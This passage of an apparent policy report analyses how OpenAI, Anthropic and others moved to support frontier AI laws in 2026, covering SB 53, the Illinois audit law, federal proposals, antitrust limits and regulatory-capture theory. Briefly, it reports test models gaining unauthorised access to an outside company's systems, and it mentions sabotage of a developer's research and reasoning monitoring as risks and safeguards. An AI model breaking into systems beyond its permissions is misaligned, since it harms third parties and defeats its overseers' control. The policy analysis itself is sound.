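| November | NBC exit poll | 56 percent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote |

The June and November figures measure different things. Blue Rose compared AI with other issues, while voters in the exit poll could call several issues major factors. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that more of them named other concerns, such as the cost of living, government corruption and the war with Iran, and says it is unclear how much AI affected the congressional elections. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, so it doesn't show how many voters cared about the risks that the RAISE Act and SB 53 address.

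The local ballot measures are clearer evidence, because voters decided a single question rather than choosing between candidates from different parties. They voted against data centres in 40 of 41 measures across ten states. Unlike the congressional results, these votes crossed party lines. However, the measures concerned land, water, power and noise, and someone who doesn't want a data centre nearby may have no opinion on incident reports or independent audits. A sponsor of the next frontier bill can reasonably conclude from the November results that voters will tolerate, and may reward, a politician who stands up to AI companies, but can conclude much less about which rules those voters want.

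## Developers' shift towards supporting regulation in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic had changed their positions well before the November elections. Both had supported an Illinois law that requires them to hire outside auditors, and OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53. Anthropic's chief executive had gone further and called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models.

The Illinois law, SB 315, was the first clear sign of this shift. It copies most of SB 53 but also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can see any material reasonably needed for the work and must describe where the company did not comply with the law, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). State officials can read the full report, and the company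 publishes a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the bill before Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July. Their support is better evidence of a real change than most of their later statements, because the law imposes a new cost on both companies and Pritzker could still have vetoed it when they backed it.

### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI's global affairs team asked California to amend SB 53. A month earlier, models that OpenAI was testing had gained access to an outside company's systems without permission. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to disclose the incident.

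OpenAI wanted the law to make developers monitor their models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents", which it defined as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. CX Today's *OpenAI’s Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy and Govern* reports that the company also wanted stronger cybersecurity rules throughout a model's development. In September OpenAI said it had also called for developers to notify any organisation whose protected systems a model had broken into.

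SB 53 mostly lets developers choose and describe their own safeguards. OpenAI was now asking the state to require specific safeguards before a model reaches the public. In that respect, its request was closer to SB 1047, a bill OpenAI had opposed, which would have required developers to secure a model before they began training it.

But OpenAI's definition of an incident was narrow. It covered what had happened in July but left out other dangers, such as a model that sabotages its own developer's research without touching anyone else's systems. It also would not have restored the requirement, cut from SB 53 in 2025, that developers tell the state when a model first reaches one of their own danger thresholds. In August 2026 OpenAI said that Astra, then unreleased, had reached such a threshold for cyberattacks (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its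 own cybersecurity incidents*). The final law requires no incident report for this, so OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily.

The request came ten days before the end of the legislative session, and there is no sign that legislators acted on it. Neither Newsom's office nor Wiener's answered Politico's questions about it. OpenAI could hardly have responded to a July incident much sooner, but the timing made the post more useful for stating a position for 2027 than for lobbying on a bill.

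Encode's Nathan Calvin welcomed the request because policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before its release. But he called OpenAI's statement that it supported SB 53 "a little funny". OpenAI had supported the law only after Newsom signed it.

### The four California bills

On 9 September, Chris Lehane announced that OpenAI was endorsing four more California bills. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) acknowledged that the company had not previously endorsed some of them and said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in capabilities. Newsom signed all four bills.

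| Bill | What it does | Signed in 2026 | Does it require audits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Tells a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for approving organisations that assess AI risks | 9 September | No |
| AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and then bars unregistered auditors from checking compliance with state law | 9 September | No |
| SB 1119 | Requires age checks, risk assessments and parental controls for companion chatbots | 10 September | Yes, on child safety |
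| AB 1864 | Makes gene-synthesis companies verify their customers and screen the genetic material they sell | 30 September | No |

The endorsements came too late to affect the bills' contents. All four had already passed the legislature, and Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 within hours of OpenAI's announcement, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*. Anthropic had endorsed those two in August. OpenAI had already endorsed SB 1119 in a letter to Newsom on 28 August (OpenAI (2026)), but that bill hardly needed the company's support, since the state Senate had passed an earlier version by 39 votes to 0 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026)).

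None of the four laws restores a provision that legislators cut from SB 53. SB 813 comes closest, because it deals with independent assessment of AI models. But its final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), says it does not require any developer to undergo an audit. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, also calls the framework voluntary. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) is therefore misleading when it refers to California's "new audit requirements".

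SB 1119 was apparently the first California law to require independent audits for AI. In 2025, legislators had removed a similar requirement from SB 243, another bill regulating companion chatbots. The new audits concern harm to children, so the state won't learn from them whether a developer is following its plan for preventing a cyberattack or the spread of a biological weapon.

SB 813 and AB 1405 could still make it easier to bring back the SB 53 audits, though the legislature would have to pass another bill. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA described AI auditing as "virtually non-existent", with no agreed procedures and no rules for auditors' conduct. The new laws address much of this complaint. Auditors will have to register, and the public will be able to report their misconduct, according to CalMatters. An approved assessor may take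 money from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. The register is due a year before the SB 53 audits would have begun, so opponents of reviving them would find it harder to argue that nobody is qualified to do them.

SB 813 also became weaker before it reached Newsom. The July version would have created a seven-member commission to write safety standards, including an advanced level for companies that went well beyond the law. The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have expertise in health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The final law has no commission, although Gizmodo reports that it does. The Senate had first passed the bill by 31 votes to 7, and it accepted the final version by 37 to 0.

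Some of the industry remained opposed, including the Business Software Alliance, a major trade association. It argued against both audit bills because California would be setting its own rules while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI had made much the same argument against state rules in 2025, but it sided with Anthropic against the Alliance on these bills.

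### Amodei's proposal for federal legislation

In 2024, Anthropic asked Wiener to sharply limit what the state could do to a developer before any harm occurred. By June 2026, Amodei argued that transparency was no longer enough and that Congress should regulate frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Under his proposal, a qualified outside organisation would test the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

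Anthropic published a more detailed framework at the same time. Under it, an evaluator would see a company's unredacted risk report, have access to its most capable models, and state in a published review whether it agreed with the company's conclusions. The timing of Anthropic's change in position roughly matched its 2024 prediction that stricter rules might make sense in two or three years.

In September, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for federal legislation. He proposed:

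- mandatory risk assessments and outside testing
- evaluators who work inside the companies
- a government power to block risky training
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Amodei opposes a general pause. But a government power to block training would go further than SB 1047's ban on unsafe releases, because it could stop a model before it existed. The waiting period has no equivalent in SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU code. It is meant to address the risk that a company uses a powerful model to speed up its own research without ever selling it, which rules on release would miss.

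OpenAI's federal requests overlap with these. Lehane wanted mandatory national requirements based on what models can do, independent assessment, incident reports, and shared standards for when development should slow or stop. He promised to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", but did not commit OpenAI to any bill then before Congress.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposal met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". The executives who backed a slowdown in September had agreed with a general aim, which is easier than accepting a 60-day delay or a government veto over training. The politics may improve for Amodei in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. But a Democratic bill could still meet resistance from the White House, as *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye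 oversight* (Stanton, 2026) notes.

### David Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, has been the most prominent critic of the developers' new position. Axios reported that he called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, meaning that companies shape regulation to serve their own interests. In September, he had told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He also asked why developers needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). Two days later, he suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose warnings had drawn attention to AI risk (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

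His question about permission was fair, since OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks in August without asking anybody. But a company that slows down alone may fall behind, much as Anthropic had argued when it endorsed SB 53. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company has a reason to continue even if all of them would prefer a slower pace. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web thought only the leading companies were in a position to slow down, and asked whether anyone believed Musk's xAI would do so voluntarily.

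The charge of capture is stronger when it concerns costs. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposed changes to SB 53 could create a "moat" around established companies. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Startups would mostly avoid these costs because they fall below SB 53's revenue threshold. Smaller competitors above the threshold are more at risk, because they would have to pay for similar monitoring out of much lower revenue.

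The charge also fits some proposals better than others. Lehane wants frontier developers to start writing voluntary standards together, "with or without government support". Companies that write the first standards may find it easier to turn their existing practices into law. The charge fits Amodei's proposed power to block training less well, because Anthropic could not stop a future administration from using it against the company. Still, a leading company may lose less than its competitors from a rule that slows everyone.

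Some people who want strict regulation share part of Sacks's concern. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for rejecting regulation but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Noah's objection is a reason for legislators to write the rules themselves, while Sacks's is an argument for fewer rules.

### How antitrust law limits an alliance of competitors

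On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially hostile to agreements between competitors to raise prices or limit production. An agreement to delay better models could look like a limit on production, and a company that loses such a case may have to pay three times the damage it caused.

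Good intentions are a weak defence for agreements that restrict competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that they could not justify a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. AI developers would face a similar difficulty if they argued that racing each other was too risky, although a court might be more sympathetic to a narrow agreement on, for example, how to test models.

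The law gives competitors much more freedom to lobby together for legislation. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that railways had not broken antitrust law by campaigning jointly for laws that would hurt the trucking industry. OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore endorse the same bill, or ask Congress to slow them both down, even if the result would benefit them.

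| What developers might do | Likely position under US antitrust law |
|---|---|
| Jointly lobby for a law that slows all of them | Generally protected |
| Slow down separately, each for its own reasons | Lawful |
| Agree on technical methods for testing models | Depends on the effect on competition |
| Agree privately to delay training or release | Serious risk of breaking the law |

The subscribers will probably need more than the executives' public statements to win. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors does not by itself support a claim that they conspired. But the suit can discourage cooperation even if it fails, because lawyers may advise the companies to avoid meetings that plaintiffs could present as evidence.

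Politicians have asked for the kind of cooperation that carries this risk. In a letter of 4 September published by the New York State Assembly (2026), legislators urged the developers to negotiate a joint framework for the pace of development, with independent checks. Such a letter does not protect the companies from federal antitrust law, because state approval can exempt private conduct only if the state has clearly adopted the policy and actively supervises what the companies do.

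Developers disagree about how much of an obstacle antitrust law is to cooperation on safety. Amodei asked the federal government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one, according to the Associated Press. Critics saw the request as an attempt to escape competition. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) included the line, "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel." In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

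Antitrust guidance could make it safer for developers to talk to each other about testing or incident reports, but they need a law to enforce a slowdown against one another. Antitrust rules therefore give them a reason to support regulation, and that reason has little to do with public relations.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic changed their positions

The July incident explains OpenAI's request to California but not the whole shift. OpenAI and Anthropic had already supported the Illinois audits, and Amodei had called for binding tests. More capable models are a better explanation for those earlier decisions. Both companies gave this reason, though it is also the most flattering one, since it suggests that their earlier positions had been right and the facts had changed.

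Developers also faced pressure from their own employees. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes a late July petition in which employees asked the US government to help them plan a slowdown. A developer that depends on a small number of researchers has to take such a request seriously. Three weeks later, OpenAI asked for changes to SB 53.

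Public opinion probably mattered most for SB 1119. The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). OpenAI would have found the law very hard to oppose. Public opinion is a weaker explanation for the request on monitoring during training, which few voters would have noticed. The election results came too late to influence anything OpenAI did in August or September, but Amodei knew them when he published his November proposal.

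OpenAI wanted a single set of rules in both 2025 and 2026. In its letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) asked California to harmonise its rules with national and global ones. In 2026 it encouraged states to adopt similar laws that Congress could later turn into a national law, which Lehane calls "reverse federalism". This explains why OpenAI praised laws modelled on California's, but not the August request, which would have made SB 53 stricter than New York's law and created the kind of difference that OpenAI usually complains about.

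Rivalry better explains that request. OpenAI had already begun to monitor everything Astra did, including its written reasoning, and had isolated its research systems more strictly. A legal duty would have made competitors pay for comparable safeguards. Anthropic had a similar interest in SB 53 in 2025. Kimura thought OpenAI's proposal might both protect the company's position and be necessary for safety, and OpenAI's public statements are not enough to separate the two motives.

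A company's support for regulation is more informative when the rules would impose costs it doesn't already bear. Anthropic's support for the Illinois audits is strong evidence by this standard. Its endorsement of AB 1864 is very weak evidence, because gene-synthesis companies will do the work. Amodei's proposed waiting period would be expensive for Anthropic, but only if Congress adopts it.

### Meta, the investors and OpenAI's president

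Meta did not make the same move. According to the AI education company SmarterX, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in a July article in *The Wall Street Journal* that the main question about superintelligence was who would get to use it. SmarterX's Paul Roetzer noted that Meta had not voluntarily submitted its models for evaluation. Axios did not list Zuckerberg among the executives who backed Amodei's call in September, although some Meta employees had signed the July petition. Meta had also disclosed an incident similar to OpenAI's, so an incident alone was not enough to change a company's policy.

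The largest donors in AI politics did not visibly change sides either. Leading the Future, funded mainly by Andreessen Horowitz's founders and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was still spending on the elections in October. In the article endorsing the four California bills, Lehane borrowed Brockman's idea of a limited period in which defenders can use AI to strengthen critical systems, and argued that policymakers had a similar chance to act. Meanwhile, Brockman's money was helping to fund a network that wanted lighter rules. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *The Guardian* that companies can't complain about an irresponsible race "while fighting commonsense guardrails".

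Lehane tried to reassure the investors by writing that federal safety rules should apply only to a handful of well-resourced developers and should not become a way to restrict open models. He also mentioned that OpenAI had signed a letter supporting such models. Investors had raised both issues in opposing SB 1047. They would have fewer objections to a federal bill that clearly protected startups and open models below the frontier, though open models at the frontier would still face the rules.

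## Which alliances got laws passed: the cases compared

The developers that asked for stricter rules in 2026 had taken very different positions in the earlier disputes. The table compares the main cases.

| Case | First proposal | What was cut | Developers | Who could block | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Safety duties before training and release, under a new state division | The division, the perjury penalty, some enforcement before harm | Anthropic cautiously in favour; Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed | Newsom | Newsom vetoed it |
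| EU code of practice | Detailed measures under an existing law | Performance indicators | Most signed; xAI signed one chapter; Meta refused | European Commission | In use, though the Act binds non-signatories too |
| SB 53, California | Whistleblower protection and public computing; later safety frameworks and audits | Audits, protection for contractors, early incident reports | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI proposed a substitute; Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI took no formal position | Newsom | Newsom signed it |
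| RAISE Act, New York | Safety plans, audits, a ban on unsafe releases | Audits before the vote; the ban and the largest fines after it | Anthropic criticised it; Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the final deal | Hochul | Hochul signed it on condition of a rewrite |
| Ten-year moratorium, Congress | A halt to most state AI laws | Five years and some exceptions, in a deal that collapsed | Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft lobbied for it; Anthropic opposed it | The Senate | The Senate removed it |
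| Campaign against Bores | Keeping a sponsor of the RAISE Act out of Congress | Not applicable | OpenAI's president helped to fund it; Anthropic gave money to the rival network's nonprofit | Voters | Bores lost to a co-sponsor of the same law |
| SB 315, Illinois | California's duties plus yearly audits | The audits survived | Anthropic and OpenAI supported it | Pritzker | Pritzker signed it |
| FRONTIER Act, Congress | Federal duties in return for a three-year block on state laws | Most of the block on state laws | Anthropic and OpenAI favour federal rules in general | Both houses and the president | In committee |

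No governor signed a ban on unsafe releases, and all three state laws that passed put their main duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Developers' support for the laws varied much more than these terms did. Only Anthropic endorsed SB 53, no large developer publicly endorsed the RAISE Act before Hochul signed it, and two backed the Illinois law, which has the strictest outside checks of the three.

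### Why companies in one industry disagree

*The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971) argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and designed mainly for its benefit. Stigler thought industries wanted four things from the state: money, control over the entry of new rivals, help against substitute products, and fixed prices. They often prefer control over entry to money, because a subsidy would attract new companies to share it. Oil refiners, for example, had won import quotas that cost consumers $5 billion a year, although the refiners would have benefited as much from $2.5 billion in cash.

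On this theory, large AI developers should have sought rules that kept newcomers out, such as a licence to train models. The state laws contain nothing like that and spare startups from the main duties. California's legislators also raised the revenue threshold when they weakened SB 53.

A less famous part of Stigler's article fits better. He observed that small companies have more political influence than their market share would suggest. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of the oil they processed each day, and the largest only 3.8 percent. Startups got similar treatment in the AI laws, though investors such as Andreessen Horowitz probably did more to win it than the startups themselves.

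Fifty years after Stigler made his best-known claim, an article in ProMarket argued that it goes too far. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises a milder version by the economist Sam Peltzman. In his version, a rule can improve health or safety and still favour large companies, because they can spread the cost of compliance over more sales. His examples include US drug testing and the bank rules of 2010, after which many small banks closed. A revenue threshold reduces this problem for startups but not for a company just above the threshold.

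Stigler wrote mostly about what an industry wants as a whole. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman 1986) explains why one company might welcome a rule that its competitors oppose. The company can gain even if the rule raises its own costs, as long as the rule makes its rivals cut output enough to raise the market price.

Their condition can be written in simplified notation. Suppose a stricter rule makes rivals withdraw *s* units of supply at the current price. For each dollar that the price then rises, buyers take *d* fewer units and rivals supply *f* more. If the company keeps its own output fixed, the price rises by *s* ÷ (*d* + *f*). The company gains if this increase is larger than the increase in its own cost per unit. With *s* = 30, *d* = 10 and *f* = 5, the price rises by $2, so a company whose own costs rise by $1 a unit gains about $1 on each unit it sells.

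The model predicts that a company will support a rule it already follows, which fits Anthropic's support for SB 53. But Anthropic could expect little advantage over its rivals from the law. By Anthropic's account, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI had similar practices, so the law would have added little burden for them, and disclosure does not force anyone to withdraw an AI model. A company that wanted to burden its rivals would also have wanted the law to cover more of them. Anthropic instead praised the exemption for smaller companies, and it endorsed the bill after legislators raised the threshold for coverage to five times the figure in Anthropic's proposal.

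OpenAI's request in August 2026 fits better because it would have made competitors pay for monitoring that OpenAI already did. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers fit poorly because only developers with over $5 billion in revenue would need them.

But a selfish motive does not make a rule harmful. Salop and Scheffman found that the effect on welfare could be positive or negative, even counting only the gains and losses of buyers and sellers. A rule that also prevented a catastrophe would have a large benefit that their main calculation leaves out.

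Bruce Yandle (1983), in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, focused more on such companies' allies. He took his title from laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they sell more illegal alcohol when the bars are shut. Officials are content because the laws are easy to administer. Yandle had gone to Washington in 1976 expecting companies to welcome his attacks on costly rules, but found that some were afraid he would succeed.

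Yandle's theory predicts that a law is most likely to pass when campaigners and a company that stands to gain want the same simple rule. SB 53 fits this quite well, because safety groups and Anthropic both supported it, and its rule is simple in that officials can check a company's revenue more easily than the danger of its models. But unlike the Sunday closing laws in Yandle's example, which shut down the bootleggers' competitors, SB 53 shuts down nobody. New York's legislature also passed a much stricter bill almost unanimously with no developer in the bootlegger's role.

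All three theories treat a company as having one interest, which is a weakness here because OpenAI's president funded a campaign for lighter rules while the company endorsed new laws. Employees also took their own position, and 1,386 people from frontier companies signed the July 2026 statement asking for government help to slow AI development, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

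### Research on AI companies' influence

Recent work on AI policy puts more weight on information than Stigler did. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely in industries where technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and regulators know much less than the companies do. Policymakers who recognise their ignorance ask for help from experts, many of whom work for the companies concerned.

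Wiener asked AI companies for suggestions, and Anthropic's staff advised his office. But California also had independent advice from the governor's working group. Legislators followed it on transparency but then rejected it on company size and protection for contractors. So better information was not enough to prevent the cuts.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that regulatory capture need not involve corruption. It also warns that other groups, such as lawyers, teachers and media companies, might use a central AI regulator to protect themselves from competition. It argues that large technology companies have often turned existing rules to their advantage instead of asking for new barriers. OpenAI tried this in its 2025 letter to Newsom, asking California to accept the EU code, which OpenAI had already signed, in place of state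 rules.

According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), companies have also used rivalry with China to argue for lighter rules in exchange for voluntary cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic both asked for closer partnership with the government on security and used similar language about national security, but they disagreed about whether Congress should override state laws.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) attributes Newsom's veto of SB 1047 to intense lobbying by the companies with more certainty than the evidence allows. The companies did lobby hard, but Newsom rejected OpenAI's main argument and gave reasons of his own. The paper is more convincing when it argues that companies and campaigners agreed early to concentrate on "guardrails" against the worst risks, which left most commercial uses of AI largely unchecked. Researchers who worry more about discrimination made a similar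 complaint about SB 1047.

### DuPont and the ozone treaty

The chemical industry split over regulating chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1986, long enough ago for historians to have studied the consequences. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, foams and aerosol sprays. In 1974 two chemists suggested that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, opposed most restrictions for the next twelve years and helped to organise an industry alliance against them. Then, in September 1986, it announced its support for international limits.

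DuPont said it was following the science, but Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's Money in the Air* that it also expected to profit. CFCs had become a low-profit business, partly because the United States had restricted their use in aerosols. DuPont had identified substitutes that would sell for five to ten times as much and that few other companies could make. But customers would not pay those prices while CFCs remained available, so DuPont needed governments to limit their supply.

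The company also feared strict American rules that wouldn't bind its foreign competitors. After British scientists discovered the hole in the ozone layer in 1985, industry leaders thought such rules were inevitable unless they acted. US producers had already lost about 20 percent of the world market because of earlier American restrictions, while European companies carried on as before. An international treaty would at least apply to producers everywhere.

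The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required a 50 percent cut in CFC production by 2000. DuPont preferred it to the faster phase-out that American regulators wanted. Six months later, after new evidence of ozone damage, the company called for a total phase-out and said the treaty was not strict enough (Los Angeles Times, *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*). In 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000.

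Maxwell and Briscoe call such alliances coalitions of "the green and the greedy" and recommend that regulators look for companies that would gain from a rule. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, stresses that the 1987 treaty was only a partial solution and that governments could later strengthen it because companies were developing alternatives.

DuPont's help had a drawback: the 1987 treaty did not cover hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), substitutes that harm the ozone layer, though less than CFCs do. Falkner writes that officials largely ignored warnings about HCFCs because they wanted replacements quickly. DuPont planned to meet up to 40 percent of future CFC demand with them. In 1990, over the company's objections, Congress limited HCFCs and set an eventual ban on the most widely used one. It also taxed the extra profits from the shrinking supply of CFCs.

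The ozone campaign did not depend on great public concern either. Dialogue Earth reports that ozone depletion ranked 14th among 28 environmental problems in an American poll from around the time the United States was considering ratification. AI's ranking of 29th among 39 political issues in mid-2026 is therefore not necessarily an obstacle to a strong law.

The comparison is limited in an important way, because DuPont could sell a replacement for CFCs but a developer cannot sell its safety framework. A developer gains from regulation mainly because careless competitors lose part of their advantage, which is probably a weaker reason to accept an expensive rule. Maxwell and Briscoe themselves thought conditions had been unusually favourable for the ozone treaty, because the costs were spread thinly over many industries. The main costs of frontier AI laws instead fall on a few rich companies.

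### Does a law need a developer's endorsement?

California offers the best evidence that a developer's endorsement helps a bill become law. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which Anthropic declined to endorse fully, and signed SB 53 three weeks after Anthropic endorsed it. A developer's endorsement makes it easier for a governor to answer the claim that a bill is unworkable.

The RAISE Act is the main evidence against the claim. Legislators passed it without an endorsement from any large developer, and Hochul signed it before OpenAI and Anthropic praised the deal. But she insisted on a text based on California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, so that endorsement may also have helped in New York.

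Both cases fit a weaker claim, that a governor wants some assurance that large companies can accept a law. A formal endorsement is only one way to provide it, and the silence of other large developers may have reassured Newsom just as much.

### Do laws settle near what leading developers already do?

SB 53 supports this claim too. Senator Scott Wiener's office said the bill "codifies" companies' voluntary commitments, and Anthropic said the bill would formalise practices many developers already followed.

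The law does more than this may suggest. A large developer must give certain employees an anonymous way to report dangers and update them monthly on its investigation. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the reports developers published with their models varied widely in detail, so a common requirement would change some companies' behaviour more than others'.

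The Illinois law counts against the claim, because its yearly audits impose a new cost even on the two developers that supported it. A revised claim, that laws end up close to what leading developers will accept, would be much harder to test, because a company can announce that it accepts a law once it can no longer stop it. Anthropic, for example, welcomed New York's final law although it had earlier objected to the 72-hour deadline.

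### Do opponents set the price of a law they fail to block?

In September 2025, SB 53 had more than 50 registered supporters and nine opponents. The opponents lost the vote, but the committee listed 13 changes that had narrowed the bill to address their concerns. Some of these changes received little attention. One protects developers from liability for false statements made in good faith and with reasonable grounds, and another bars cities and counties from writing their own rules for frontier models.

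The serious objections to SB 53 came after Wiener added duties for developers. According to LegiScan, a Senate committee recommended the bill in April 2025 for the consent calendar, the list of bills that legislators pass without debate. At that point it covered only whistleblowers and public computing.

Opponents did not get everything they asked for. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before they could be fined, but legislators gave them no grace period. The opponents also argued that the whistleblower section was unnecessary, because state labour law and federal law already protected employees who reported unsafe conditions or illegal conduct. Legislators narrowed the section but kept it.

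Meta's refusal to sign the EU code is a case in which opposition bought nothing, because the text was already final.

New York suggests a different account of who decides what concessions a bill needs. Hochul's first proposal went further than the local technology association had reportedly asked. She could block the bill, and her own preferences seem to have mattered more than the exact demands of its opponents. Concessions to vocal opponents do little good if they don't answer the objections of the person with the veto, as happened with SB 1047, when Wiener made large concessions and still lost the bill.

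### Do electoral threats deter sponsors?

Hochul made her proposal only weeks after Leading the Future named Bores as a target, and that timing is the best support for this claim in these cases. But the only direct evidence of a connection is one source's guess. Utah's legislature dropped a frontier bill in 2026 after pressure from the White House, not from a super PAC.

The sponsors, Bores and Gounardes, proposed a stronger law after the campaign against Bores began. This is better evidence, and it counts against the claim.

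This could change if, as *The Closing Window* (2026) predicts, AI companies gain political and economic power and lobby against restraint, perhaps with the help of AI-generated persuasion. The paper cites one case in which a company apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit its critics. The prediction seems too simple for OpenAI and Anthropic, which asked for more regulation in 2026, but it fits the donors better. Leading the Future responded to its losses in November by saying that "2028 will show who actually cares", according to Gage.

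### Why the cases cannot settle these claims

Stigler's article also contains a better test, of whether railways had used state limits on truck weights to hold back a competitor. He compared the limits in 48 states in the early 1930s and found that they were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where railways competed less with trucks because the average rail journey was longer, and where the roads were better. For four-wheel trucks, these factors explained about half the variation between states.

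The frontier AI cases are three state laws and one prominent veto. New York and Illinois both copied most of California's text, so the three laws are only partly independent successes for the same approach.

Too much also changed between Newsom's two decisions. By September 2025 he had:

- a bill without a release ban, audits or a new regulator
- an endorsement from Anthropic
- a report from experts he had chosen himself
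- stronger evidence that models could help with biological weapons
- no public demand for a veto from Google, Meta or OpenAI.

Any one of these might have been enough, or he might have needed several. Separating their effects would require a similar bill that lacked only one of them, such as a version of SB 53 that no developer had endorsed. New York's bill comes closest, but it went through a different procedure and to a different governor, Hochul, who could follow Newsom's example.

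Some explanations are easier to support from the available records than others. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) studies requests for public comment as a way of bringing evidence to regulators. Researchers can compare those comments with the final rule, but Wiener's talks with companies and governors' talks with sponsors left no such record. Relying on published letters may therefore overstate the influence of trade associations and understate that of governors.

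Finally, the table mainly contains proposals that got far enough to attract attention. It leaves out bills that sponsors weakened or abandoned before introducing them, and developers may have had the most influence on those.

### Three kinds of coalition

The alliance behind SB 53 paired safety groups with a willing developer. Encode and the Secure AI Project had a clear proposal, and Anthropic knew what a developer could do in practice. Maxwell and Briscoe advise looking for companies that stand to gain, which supports this approach. It is most useful for technical rules that few voters follow, and it can produce more than disclosure, as the Illinois audits show. Its weakness is that it depends on a company whose interests may change.

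Other campaigners want a broad alliance of unions, parents and communities that does not need an AI developer. Gage calls one part of this movement "AI Populists". They think the main problem is who controls AI, and they want Democrats to be the party that confronts AI companies.

This kind of alliance has won the clearest popular victories. In November 2026, voters on the left and the right joined to defeat data centres in local votes. Nearly half of those votes were in Ohio, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. California's legislature has also passed a requirement for independent audits out of concern for children, in its law on companion chatbots, but has not done so out of concern about catastrophes.

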